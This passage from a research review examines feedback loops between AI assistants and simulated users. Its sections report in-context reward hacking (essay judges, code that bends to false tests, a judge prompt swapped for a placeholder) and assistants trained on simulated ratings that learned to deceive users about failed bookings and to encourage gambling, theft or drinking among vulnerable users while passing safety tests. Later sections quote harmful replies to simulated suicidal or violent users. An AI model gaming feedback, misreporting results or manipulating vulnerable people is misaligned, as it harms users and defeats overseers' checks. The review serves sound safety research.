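Double counting could take a group from 0.5 to 0.89, which simple averaging would not do. If everyone is at 0.52, gets 0.52 back from the assistant and treats it as independent evidence, they all move to 0.54, then to 0.58, 0.65, 0.78 and 0.93 over the next four rounds. A bias in Llama in favour of Obama could produce the same movement. Repeated runs would help to distinguish the two explanations, because double counting amplifies chance leanings and so should sometimes take a group well below 0.5, while a favourable bias should push every group upwards.

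In Setup C, 100 simulated users express their beliefs in sentences. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, plays both the users and the assistant, although an appendix names Llama as the assistant in all three setups. The users' starting beliefs come from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. The four topics include population decline and whether the late US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her ideals by not retiring.

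In each round, the user first tells the assistant its belief. The assistant reads this along with other users' statements and replies with a belief in under ten words. The user then reads the reply, with a reminder that the assistant has expertise and that the user has, for example, "moderately high trust" in it, and writes an updated belief. Another model, GPT-4.1, rates each belief from 0 to 1, where the endpoints are two extreme positions, and the researchers calculate how spread out the beliefs are.

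In the Ginsburg simulation, the users began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were near 0.9. All four topics ended near 0.9 or 0.1, and the researchers report the same pattern across eight runs. Some users switched sides, for example from fearing population decline to welcoming it if well managed, and others moved to a hedged position.

Some of this narrowing could have come from the instructions. Under the prompt, the assistant must choose one of the existing beliefs, and users must take an "unambiguous stance". Both instructions make it harder for a group to settle on a mixed view. Copying can also remove diversity without persuading anyone. If 100 users each copied the statement of a randomly chosen user every round, it would take about 200 rounds on average for all the statements to be copies of one original. The language models often paraphrased,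 so Setup C isn't pure copying, but copying is a useful baseline. A run in which the assistant answered without seeing the group's beliefs would test the feedback loop more directly.

The researchers also describe a simulation they dropped, in which 100 simulated users questioned a tutor and then edited a shared list of 100 statements that the tutor could read. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the list (research integrity from round 700 in one, the thalamus from round 1,900 in the other). The program cut the list back to 100 items after each edit, and when the researchers removed this limit, the lock-in disappeared. They concluded that the limit was the main cause.

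### Simulated users agree too easily

Simulated users' opinions can also converge without an assistant. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 people discussing controversial topics in groups of four, then gave language models the same people's backgrounds and opening opinions and had them repeat the discussions. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among the people and by 0.34 among simulated users based on Llama-3.1-8B. For opinions in public posts, it fell by 0.08 and 0.18 respectively. The simulated users moved too far towards whatever their partners said. After the team trained the model on other groups' human discussions, the standard deviation among simulated users fell by 0.06 in private and 0.11 in public.

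These groups had no central assistant learning from them, so at least some of the convergence in Setup C may come from how language models play people. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that connected language models typically reach a consensus, and that where they settle seems to depend on the topic and the model's own biases. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), most of the models tested formed a consensus, but GPT-4.1 became more divided when the researchers assigned its simulated users to groups, with the spread of opinion rising from 0.47 to 0.58. Setup C might therefore have ended differently with another model or prompt. No team appears to have published a direct replication.

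### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for lock-in among real users in WildChat-1M, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They expected the range of ideas in users' messages to shrink over time, and to shrink faster after a new version replaced an old one, because the new version had learned from more recent human data.

Language models extracted the concepts from each conversation, and a clustering program arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. The main measure, lineage diversity, is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains both concepts in a random pair. It is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be about 0.67 if that branch held one percent of the concepts for every pair. The main analysis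 used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

The first prediction had mixed results. Diversity on these value-laden topics fell over time among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 conversations, and both trends were statistically significant. The second prediction had stronger support. The team tested it with a regression kink design, which fits a curve on each side of a date and tests whether the slope changes there. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three version switches with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. With other measures of diversity, the evidence for the last GPT-3.5 switch was weak, and one measure pointed upwards.

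The team then followed the most active one percent of users, allowing for time, language and differences between individuals. Each version switch was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were significant (p = 0.035 and 0.030), and the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Topic entropy, which measures how evenly a user's conversations spread across topics, dropped by 0.106 per switch, about a seventh of the typical variation that the statistical model leaves unexplained. Neither of the two significant results would remain significant under a strict correction for running six tests, though such a correction is severe for measures that overlap this much.

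The main difficulty is that the measures count concepts, while the hypothesis is about beliefs. Two people arguing opposite sides of abortion would mention many of the same concepts, and a user who stopped asking about religion might not have changed any opinions. A real effect of the new versions also would not prove that there was a loop, because a new version differs from the old one in abilities and style. Those differences could change what people use it for even if it had learned nothing from its users.

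Users' habits could explain part of the gradual decline. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) cites work on WildChat that found users' opening messages become more similar and stable over time. The analysis of individual users controls for gradual trends, but something else that happened on the day of a switch could still cause an abrupt change. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't sure why diversity drops and call the results early-stage evidence. They suggest a randomised experiment with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

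They also describe WildChat as free of self-selection bias, which is hard to accept because its users opted in, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), these users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers collect their conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that they differed from users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and warns that findings from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user. A larger release of WildChat now runs to July 2025 and covers several newer models, so researchers could test whether the same drops appear at later model switches.

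### Population models with other endings

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a similar loop in which AI can improve or worsen what a population believes. Each person receives only one piece of evidence, at the start. People then repeatedly average their neighbours' beliefs with the output of an AI system trained on the population. The rules guarantee that everyone eventually agrees, so the paper examines whether AI brings this shared belief closer to the average of the original evidence than conversation alone would.

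Suppose one group is twice the size of another. It holds two-thirds of the evidence, but if people listen mostly to their own group, its influence on the final belief can approach 80 percent even without AI. If both groups rely on the AI equally and its training gives the larger group more than 80 percent of the weight, the AI always makes the error worse. More balanced weights can help, but the same weights may do harm in a society that is more or less segregated. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some choice of weights reliably helps across the range of societies they consider if the AI updates slowly enough, but essentially none does if it updates too quickly.

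They also find that separate systems, each trained on the people who know a topic first-hand, improve learning on every topic, and that replacing them with one global system worsens learning on at least one. This bears on Qiu and colleagues' argument that personalising assistants would merely divide one large echo chamber into many small ones. Even if that happened, the small chambers could settle on different beliefs, so the population would keep more of its diversity. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulations of writing style, where stronger personalisation left more variety between authors in the long run.

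Other models focus on how much people know. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), a simulated population could learn from AI systems that learned from the population in turn. This population ended up about as well adapted to a changing world as one in which everyone learned alone. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) tracks the skill of people and AI models and the size and quality of a shared archive. It finds that knowledge can grow, stagnate, recover, oscillate or collapse, depending on the settings. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) shows how using AI can benefit each person but leave everyone worse off, if AI models deteriorate by training on their own output.

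The settings therefore matter a great deal, and researchers often have to guess them. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes this criticism of another model, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. In that model, people who rely on AI stop doing the learning that adds to public knowledge. Whether knowledge collapses depends largely on how readily people cut back their own effort when AI can do the work, and nobody has yet measured how readily they do.

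## What does an assistant learn when simulated users supply its feedback?

People also shape an assistant by rating its replies. The ratings can affect its later replies in the same conversation or, through retraining, its next version. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) surveys both kinds of method. Simulated users can supply the ratings in both cases, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) points to a growing body of work that presents this as promising. But a rating is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so an assistant can sometimes raise its ratings without getting any better.

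### Higher scores for worse essays

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) defines in-context reward hacking by comparing two scores for the same piece of work. One comes from a language model acting as a judge, whose feedback the writer sees and tries to satisfy. The other comes from people who apply the same criteria. Hacking occurs when the judge's score after round $t$, $s_t$, keeps rising over the rounds while the human score, $h_t$, stalls or falls, so that the gap $s_t - h_t$ widens. Some researchers also use the term for harmful side effects, but this definition needs only one goal and an imperfect measure of it.

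The team tested the idea on 23 personal essays from college applications. The same language model played the author and the judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Three people then scored each draft with the same rubric. No reader saw two drafts from the same sequence, so they couldn't reward a draft for improving on the previous one.

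With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the readers did. The readers' scores fell in the last round. The judge and the readers agreed strongly only on grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising.

One published run shows that visibly doing what the judge has just asked for can be enough to raise a score. The essay in that run is about a student who leads a school speaking team and learns to inspire people instead of forcing them. After the first rewrite, the judge asked for deeper reflection on what the experience meant. The author changed a few words at the start and added two closing sentences that stated the lesson explicitly, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. Single scores are noisy, though: the next draft was word for word the same, yet its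 score for detail fell from 9 to 7. The published run also has no human scores for comparison.

To test whether model judges give high scores in general, Pan and colleagues had the same model score each draft without seeing the earlier conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, which suggests that the shared history caused the inflation. The gap between model and human scores also shrank, and was no longer statistically significant, when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. But each arrangement had only 23 sequences, so the study could have missed a modest gap. With GPT-4 the effect was weaker, and the human scores rose again in the later rounds.

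### Correct programs and false feedback

Newer models have a related problem when they write code. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a method for training models to revise code over several rounds, but it also reports tests of what happens when the feedback is wrong.

Each problem came with four tests that supplied feedback and a larger set that the model never saw. Each test paired an input with the output expected from the program. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two of the four feedback tests, which made both wrong. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. A correct program fails only the two swapped tests, so a model that has written one sees only false feedback and has to choose between that feedback and the problem statement.

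| Model | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 73.4 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 8B after COBALT training | 47.0 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| The same, with false feedback in training | 47.7 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 50.5 |

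*Percentage of correct programs on 184 problems, by the number of rounds of feedback.*

GPT-5 often changed a correct program to satisfy a false test, then changed it back when the next round showed a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse over most rounds, although it improved steadily on problems with correct tests. In most models, only a minority of the bad edits were crude tricks, such as writing the expected answer into the program. More often, the model treated its earlier reading of the problem as mistaken and began to solve a different one.

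Training the model to do well on tests made such edits more common. Chen and colleagues counted 229 from Qwen3 8B, a small open model, before this training and 855 after it. The increase exaggerates the damage, because an edited program counted only if it also passed the two sound tests, which the trained model, as a better programmer, does more often. Over eight rounds, the original model's share of correct programs fell by 10 percent of its starting value, and the trained model's fell by 12 percent. When the team added examples with false feedback to the training data, the count dropped to 85 and the programs improved over the rounds. The same swapping method produced the faults in training and in the test, so the model may be less resistant to other kinds of false feedback.

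The outcome fits the definition of reward hacking, since the program passes more of the tests that supply feedback and fewer of the tests that measure whether it works. It is still debatable whether all of this is reward hacking, because a programmer whose client insists on a strange output might reasonably conclude that the client wants it.

A score can also improve because the measurement has broken. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report, describes a system in which one language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of another that rated code quality. At one point it replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The rating model then returned text without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. These default scores happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the model's own scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96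 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder. No weights had changed, but the new instructions would have applied to every later use, unlike a bad edit in one conversation.

The feedback in these loops came from a model marking essays, from program tests or from a comparison with reference ratings, not from a simulated user. A simulated user's feedback in a conversation would be less explicit. Suppose Ruth, the simulated teacher with insomnia, replies coldly when the assistant says that the evidence for magnesium is weak, and warmly when it says that many people find it helpful. The assistant has then seen which answer she prefers and may give it again. To test for in-context reward hacking, a team would record her satisfaction after every round and have people who had not seen the conversation check the advice. The team would also need to compare her with real users, since *PRISM-X* (2026)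 found that the assistant's next turn was less sycophantic when a simulated user was more flattering, but more sycophantic when a real person was.

### Training on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on simulated users' ratings in four settings to study what happens when ratings change an assistant's weights.

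| Setting | The user's situation | Turns | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as drinking, gambling or theft | 1 | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | 2 | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | 2 | Leave out the risks |
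| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | 1 | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the assistant had to learn approaches that worked across many situations. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In three of the settings, the same model also played the user who gave the rating. Its portrayal of the user was too unrealistic in the advice setting, so GPT-4o-mini played the user there.

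The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The program didn't take a single number but used the probability the model gave to each possible rating:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k)$$

If the model gives a 7 with probability 0.5, a 6 with probability 0.2 and an 8 with probability 0.3, the reward is the weighted average, 7.1. The team then treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as ones a person would give a thumbs up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as ones they would give a thumbs down. They trained the assistant on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely, and doesn't need two replies to the same message. The new version then had new conversations, and the cycle repeated.

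Training selects replies by how their scores compare with each other. If every reply scores between 6.9 and 7.3, the highest are still treated as liked and the lowest as disliked, so a slight preference for encouragement among the simulated users can steer the training. This may help explain why harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles, even though the assistant was almost entirely well behaved at the start. In one example, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets asks whether she may take medicine from work and sell it. The trained assistant calls the plan clever and tells her how to avoid being noticed.

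In two of the settings, the design rewarded this kind of behaviour. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, a user who did the harmful thing had a good experience and could then give higher ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both features are unrealistic. They aimed to show that such behaviour can arise, and they don't claim to estimate how often it would. The behaviour also arose in another family of models, Gemma-2, including one more than three times the size of the original assistant.

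The simulation compresses the developer's retraining cycle, but each conversation in this experiment lasts only one or two turns, so no simulated user experiences months of use. The team also tried to optimise over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an assistant would learn to make a user dependent over weeks because dependent users give better ratings later.

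### When only two users in a hundred are vulnerable

Not everyone who mentions a craving probably wants encouragement, so the team created two kinds of user for the therapy setting. Vulnerable users came with notes describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rated encouragement highly. The others came with notes describing them as independent, and they preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with everyone else.

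This depends on recognising them. Suppose that a harmful reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by $a$ and lowers anyone else's by $b$. If the assistant believes that a user is vulnerable with probability $q$, a harmful reply pays when

$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b$$

Without any clue to who is vulnerable, $q$ is 0.02 and $a$ would have to be more than 49 times $b$ for a harmful reply to raise the average rating, so the majority's ratings protect the minority. If 90 percent of vulnerable users mention some trait that only 1 percent of the others mention, then 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098), or about 65 percent, of the users with that trait are vulnerable. For these users, a harmful reply raises the average rating even if $a$ and $b$ are equal.

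The assistant can tell vulnerable users from others by a trait unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned to treat them differently even faster than when the notes described gullibility. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the assistant could tell users apart only by how they replied. It gave harmful answers in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

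Common safety tests would probably miss such an assistant. Even when all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies in training, scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed. When 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. The test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

### Safeguards with mixed results

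The team mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. The change did improve the assistant's scores on the public tests, so a developer might have concluded that it had worked.

Another approach was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though it had instructions to treat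 hiding an error as deception.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem in which training models to tell the truth can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect. When known bad behaviours become less frequent in a simulation, researchers therefore also need to check what replaced them. In the booking setting, the most direct check would be whether users ended up knowing that they had no ticket.

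### Hearts from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained an assistant on real people's reactions, using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from its chatbot, Meta AI. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a model on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would receive one. This predictor is a very limited simulated user, since it can't hold a conversation and only gives the probability of one reaction.

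At first, the predictor did well: its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users across ten versions of the chatbot not trained to earn hearts. The team then trained three versions of a larger model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. In a live comparison with at least a million messages per version, hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the moderate version and 28 percent with the aggressive one.

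The share of replies containing "bye" rose too, from 0.72 percent in the baseline to 2.0 percent in the moderate version and 2.8 percent in the aggressive one. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The predictor had learned this association, and the assistant began to say goodbye before the conversation was over. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version kept saying goodbye.

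These farewells probably explain little of the rise in hearts. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 2 percent more of its replies. Even if each of those was still twice as likely as average to earn a heart, they would add only about 2 percent to the total, compared with the 28 percent that the team measured. The rest must have come from people reacting to other changes, such as the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. But the assistant was also exploiting a mistake in the predictor. Comparing how often real users gave hearts to replies with and without an unnecessary goodbye would show how large that mistake was.

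At a baseline of one heart per thousand replies, a million messages produce about 1,000 hearts, and a 28 percent rise adds 280. The team calculated that the true rise was probably between 19 and 37 percent for the aggressive version and between 1 and 19 percent for the moderate one. These ranges are probably too narrow because they treat every message as independent, when one enthusiastic person can give many hearts.

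As hearts increased, helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and by 16 percent in the aggressive one. The predictor also penalised some proper refusals, since people rarely give a heart to an assistant that has turned them down. The separate rewards for safety and helpfulness limited these effects. The simulated experiment had no such rewards in its main runs, which may be one reason why it produced an assistant that encouraged theft, while Meta's team reported unwanted goodbyes.

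The live test can't rule out that an assistant would target vulnerable people. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where some users may well be vulnerable, but a heart doesn't show whether the advice was good. If 2 percent of the 100,000 hearts in the training data came from vulnerable people, that would be 2,000 examples. Nobody knows whether an assistant could learn to recognise such people from that many examples, especially as the predictor saw only the last ten turns of a conversation.

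### A weakness in people or in the simulator?

A rising score from simulated users could mean that the assistant has improved, that it has learned to exploit a weakness people share, or that it has learned to exploit a quirk of the program simulating them. In the booking setting, the false claim of success would probably work on people at first, since they can't see the failed booking either. The therapy setting is less clear because the researchers decided which simulated users would reward encouragement. The experiment shows what an assistant learns if such users exist, but not whether they do.

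Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would have to behave this way, which is plausible. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people checking their answers. That is evidence that people can be misled, but the study used factual and coding questions rather than requests for support with an addiction.

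Other experiments suggest that assistants can exploit a particular simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an assistant for practical tasks with a language model as the user. When the researchers set the user's randomness very low, so that its responses varied little, the assistant kept earning high scores in training while its actual ability at the tasks declined. The researchers suspect that it had learned phrasings that drew favourable responses from that model. With a more varied simulated user, its ability did not decline. Varied responses make a single quirk harder to exploit, but they can't remove a bias that the simulator shows every time.

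Sometimes the weakness is in the model that gives the scores. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), an assistant held whole conversations with a simulated user while a separate model scored its replies. The researchers hoped that the scoring model would detect repetitive habits if it had the conversation as context. The assistant still learned to raise its score by asking several questions at once and offering lists of options, much as it had when trained on single replies. A team that sees a score rise therefore needs to know whether the simulated user's behaviour also changed.

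### Telling the two apart

An easy first check is to test the assistant with a simulated user that played no part in its training. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to write like people while a small language model judged them. Some learned to produce very long replies, repeat earlier lines or put several alternative answers in brackets. These tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge that the researchers had kept out of training. *MIMESIS* (2026) applied the same idea to simulated users. Assistants trained with its purpose-built simulator did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, with all nine user models kept out of training.

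If a gain disappears when the assistant is tested with a new simulator, the assistant has probably learned something specific to the old one, though the new simulator may instead be less realistic. If the gain remains, it could still come from a flaw language models share, such as agreeing too readily. Testing with more simulators that have the same flaw would not reveal it, so a decisive test has to involve real people.

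Researchers could keep a copy of the assistant from before training and randomly assign people to talk to the old or the new version without telling them which. They would need to measure what happened to these people as well as collect their ratings, because people might rate an assistant more highly either for helping them or for misleading them.

| Simulated users' ratings | People's ratings | Outcome for people | Most likely explanation |
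|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | No higher | Same or worse | The assistant exploits the simulator |
| Higher | Higher | Better | The assistant has improved |
| Higher | Higher | Worse | The assistant exploits a weakness in people |

Both explanations can be partly true. If training raises the simulated ratings by three points and the human ratings by one, and people are worse off, then about a third of the gain in simulated ratings reflects a human weakness and the rest is specific to the simulator. This assumes that simulated users and people use the scale the same way, which the team could check by having both groups rate the same replies before training.

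The booking setting would suit such a trial because the stakes can be low. Participants would try to book an imaginary trip, rate the assistant, find out whether the booking had gone through, and rate the assistant again. If they rated the trained version higher than the old one at first but lower after learning the truth, it would have gained its early advantage by exploiting what they couldn't see. If they didn't rate it higher even at first, the false claims would have raised ratings only from the simulated user.

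It would also help to record how often the assistant tries to manipulate people, separately from whether it succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did this in experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. An assistant might constantly use a trick it learned from a simulator without affecting anyone in the trial. Its developer would still want to know, because the trick might work on other people.

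Effects confined to a small vulnerable minority are the hardest to test. If the trained assistant raises ratings by 3 points among 2 percent of users and changes nothing for the others, the average rises by 0.06. If individual ratings typically vary by about 2 points, a trial would need roughly 17,000 people per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the team could recruit only people from the vulnerable group, fewer than ten per version would be enough in principle. The simulation can help the team decide whom to recruit by showing which cues the assistant responds to. Such a trial would be harmless if the cue were a favourite colour, but if it is a gambling addiction, the team can't ethically let the assistant encourage participants to gamble. The team could instead ask them to compare written replies to someone else's problem, though people may prefer more sensible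 advice for a stranger than for themselves.

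## Can simulation reveal psychological harms that build over weeks?

Several teams have studied harms that no trial could ethically risk in real people by simulating users who are depressed, deluded or suicidal. Some scripted the user's decline and studied how assistants responded. Others let the simulated user react to the assistant and measured whether the user got worse.

### From news reports to 2,160 scenarios

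*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases, three for each of six conditions: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. In one of the addiction cases, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment travelled to meet a Meta chatbot that he believed was a woman. He fell, was badly injured and later died.

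GPT-5 reduced each of the 18 cases to what the chatbot had done and what followed. In one case, a man thought a company had killed his chatbot companion. The chatbot had acted out an intimate relationship with him and never corrected his belief that it was real. GPT-5 then wrote five new scenarios per case for each of 24 groups of users, defined by four age bands, two genders and three income levels, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. Each kept the chatbot's harmful pattern but changed the circumstances. The man's case, for example, led to a scenario about a teenager whose assistant agrees that his family's limits on devices are unjust.

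The 18 entries are weaker evidence than 18 separate cases of harm would be. Two men appear twice, each time under a different condition. None of the three anorexia entries describes a particular person who came to harm. One is about bots on a companion site, another is about a helpline chatbot that its operator shut down, and the third is about researchers who posed as teenagers.

### A decline fixed in advance

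Clinicians describe some conditions as a series of stages. In the model of psychosis that the team used, people at stage 1 are withdrawn and doing worse at school or work, and 6 percent go on to develop psychosis. People at stage 4 have psychotic symptoms but not yet the full illness, and 49 percent go on to develop it. The models for addiction, anorexia and depression also have four stages, and the one for suicide has three. The homicide model has five and comes from a paper on the Bosnian genocides.

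For each scenario, GPT-5 wrote one or two ordinary opening messages and then three to five messages per stage. In one addiction scenario, a child called Mia begins by telling the assistant about her puppy. At stage 1 she calls it her secret best friend, and at stage 3 she is late for ballet because she would rather talk to it. When she can't reach it at stage 4, she cries, shakes and threatens to smash her iPad.

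A program sent each assistant these messages in order, and the assistant could see the whole conversation so far. But its replies could not change the next message. Even if it persuaded Mia at stage 1 to talk to her mother, she would still send the messages for stages 2, 3 and 4. In the earlier notation, $F$ does not depend on the reply $r_t$.

Starting a simulated user at stage 4 would save effort but couldn't show what had brought the user there. Writing the earlier stages in advance gives the assistant a fuller history but has the same limitation. The study measures how assistants respond to someone who is getting worse, not whether they make anyone worse. It also fits the whole decline into about 19 messages with no days between them. But every assistant faces exactly the same user, which makes comparing them fairer.

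### How four assistants responded

The assistants were GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 27B and Euryale, a community-tuned model that people use for companionship and role-play. GPT-5-mini rated each reply as helpful if it made further harm less likely, harmful if it made further harm more likely, and neutral if it did neither. Excluding the opening messages, it rated 53 percent of replies as helpful, 10 percent as neutral and 37 percent as harmful.

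| Stage | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B | Euryale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 | 41.2 | 50.9 | 54.9 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 37.3 | 44.7 | 60.1 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 30.8 | 35.2 | 60.9 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 25.5 | 31.7 | 60.5 |
| 5 (homicide only) | 7.9 | 34.4 | 47.7 | 86.5 |

*Percentage of replies judged harmful, by clinical stage.*

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues conclude that every assistant except GPT-5 breaks down in the most extreme crises. But only the homicide scenarios have a fifth stage, and these were difficult throughout. Gemma and Llama both gave a smaller share of harmful replies at stage 5 than across all homicide stages, where their rates were 60.9 and 41.4 percent. Only Euryale did worse at stage 5, where 86.5 percent of its replies were harmful, compared with 77.4 percent across all homicide stages.

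The falling rates in the table are evidence that most of these assistants handle early signs of distress badly. The team also stresses that 54.8 percent of harmful replies came in the first two stages, when the signs are still indirect. This is weaker evidence because those stages make up 12 of the 24 across the six conditions, so we would expect about half the harmful replies there anyway.

Hindsight may partly explain even those rates. The judge received a description of the scenario, including its expected ending, but not the earlier conversation. A judge given the information that Mia will become dependent may score a friendly reply to a girl talking about her puppy poorly, although the assistant had little reason for concern. The team could test this by having the judge score the replies again without the expected ending. It had not compared the judge's decisions with those of clinicians,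 which it lists as future work.

Replies to elderly users had 23.5 percent lower odds of being helpful than replies to other adults. But GPT-5 wrote different scenarios for each group, so the assistants may have been responding more to the scenario than to the user's age. Age, gender and income together explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

### Fifteen ways to make things worse

To find patterns in the 51,693 harmful replies, the team paired each one with the message it answered and turned the pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A clustering program then grouped similar pairs.

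| Group | Share of harmful replies | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating aggression | 22.5% | Encouraging revenge; treating aggression as normal |
| Minimising distress | 35.1% | Treating pain as manageable; treating signs of psychosis as coincidences |
| Unhelpful support | 29.8% | Encouraging risky acts; keeping the talk light; calling serious distress normal; reinforcing paranoia; refusing to help; treating preparations for death as normal; romanticising attachment to an AI; sympathising without guidance; encouraging escapism |
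| Enabling eating disorders | 12.6% | Praising control over food; presenting fasting as healthy |

In one suicide scenario, the user put the bills on automatic payment and left important papers in a folder for a niece. Gemma called this practical and brave. In a homicide scenario, a girl wrote that she had shoved her father, who hit a table and went quiet. Gemma told her it was proud of her, while GPT-5 asked whether he was conscious and breathing. Llama produced 98.4 percent of the replies in the refusal cluster, most of which said only "I can't help with that."

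The team gave three of the fifteen clusters the same name, "Minimizing Emotional Distress", so the patterns overlap. Some also reflect the user's problem as much as the assistant's mistake. For example, 94.3 percent of the replies in the eating disorder group came from anorexia scenarios. This was likely from the start, because the program grouped the replies partly by what the user had written. The patterns still give developers a useful list of faults to test for.

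### What a simulated patient's questionnaire measures

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the lock-in study, tried to measure the user's decline directly in *EmoAgent*. GPT-4o played nine patients, three each with depression, delusions and psychosis, based on profiles that clinical psychologists wrote. The patients talked to four popular characters on the companion site Character.AI, including a domineering chief executive called Alex Volkov. Each character used two conversational styles, which the site calls Meow and Roar.

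The conversations lasted ten rounds, and the patients replied to what the characters wrote. A third program changed the subject when a topic was exhausted and steered the conversation towards sensitive areas where the character might misbehave. Before and after each conversation, the patient filled in a clinical questionnaire for its condition. The deterioration rate is the share of conversations after which the score was worse, even by one point.

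Depression scores worsened after 34 percent of conversations in the Meow style and 45 percent in the Roar style. Psychosis scores worsened after 48 percent in Meow and 40 percent in Roar, and delusion scores after 92 and 95 percent. Depression scores rose after all 24 conversations with Alex Volkov in the Roar style. In seven of them, the rise was at least 5 points out of 27, which clinicians consider a meaningful change.

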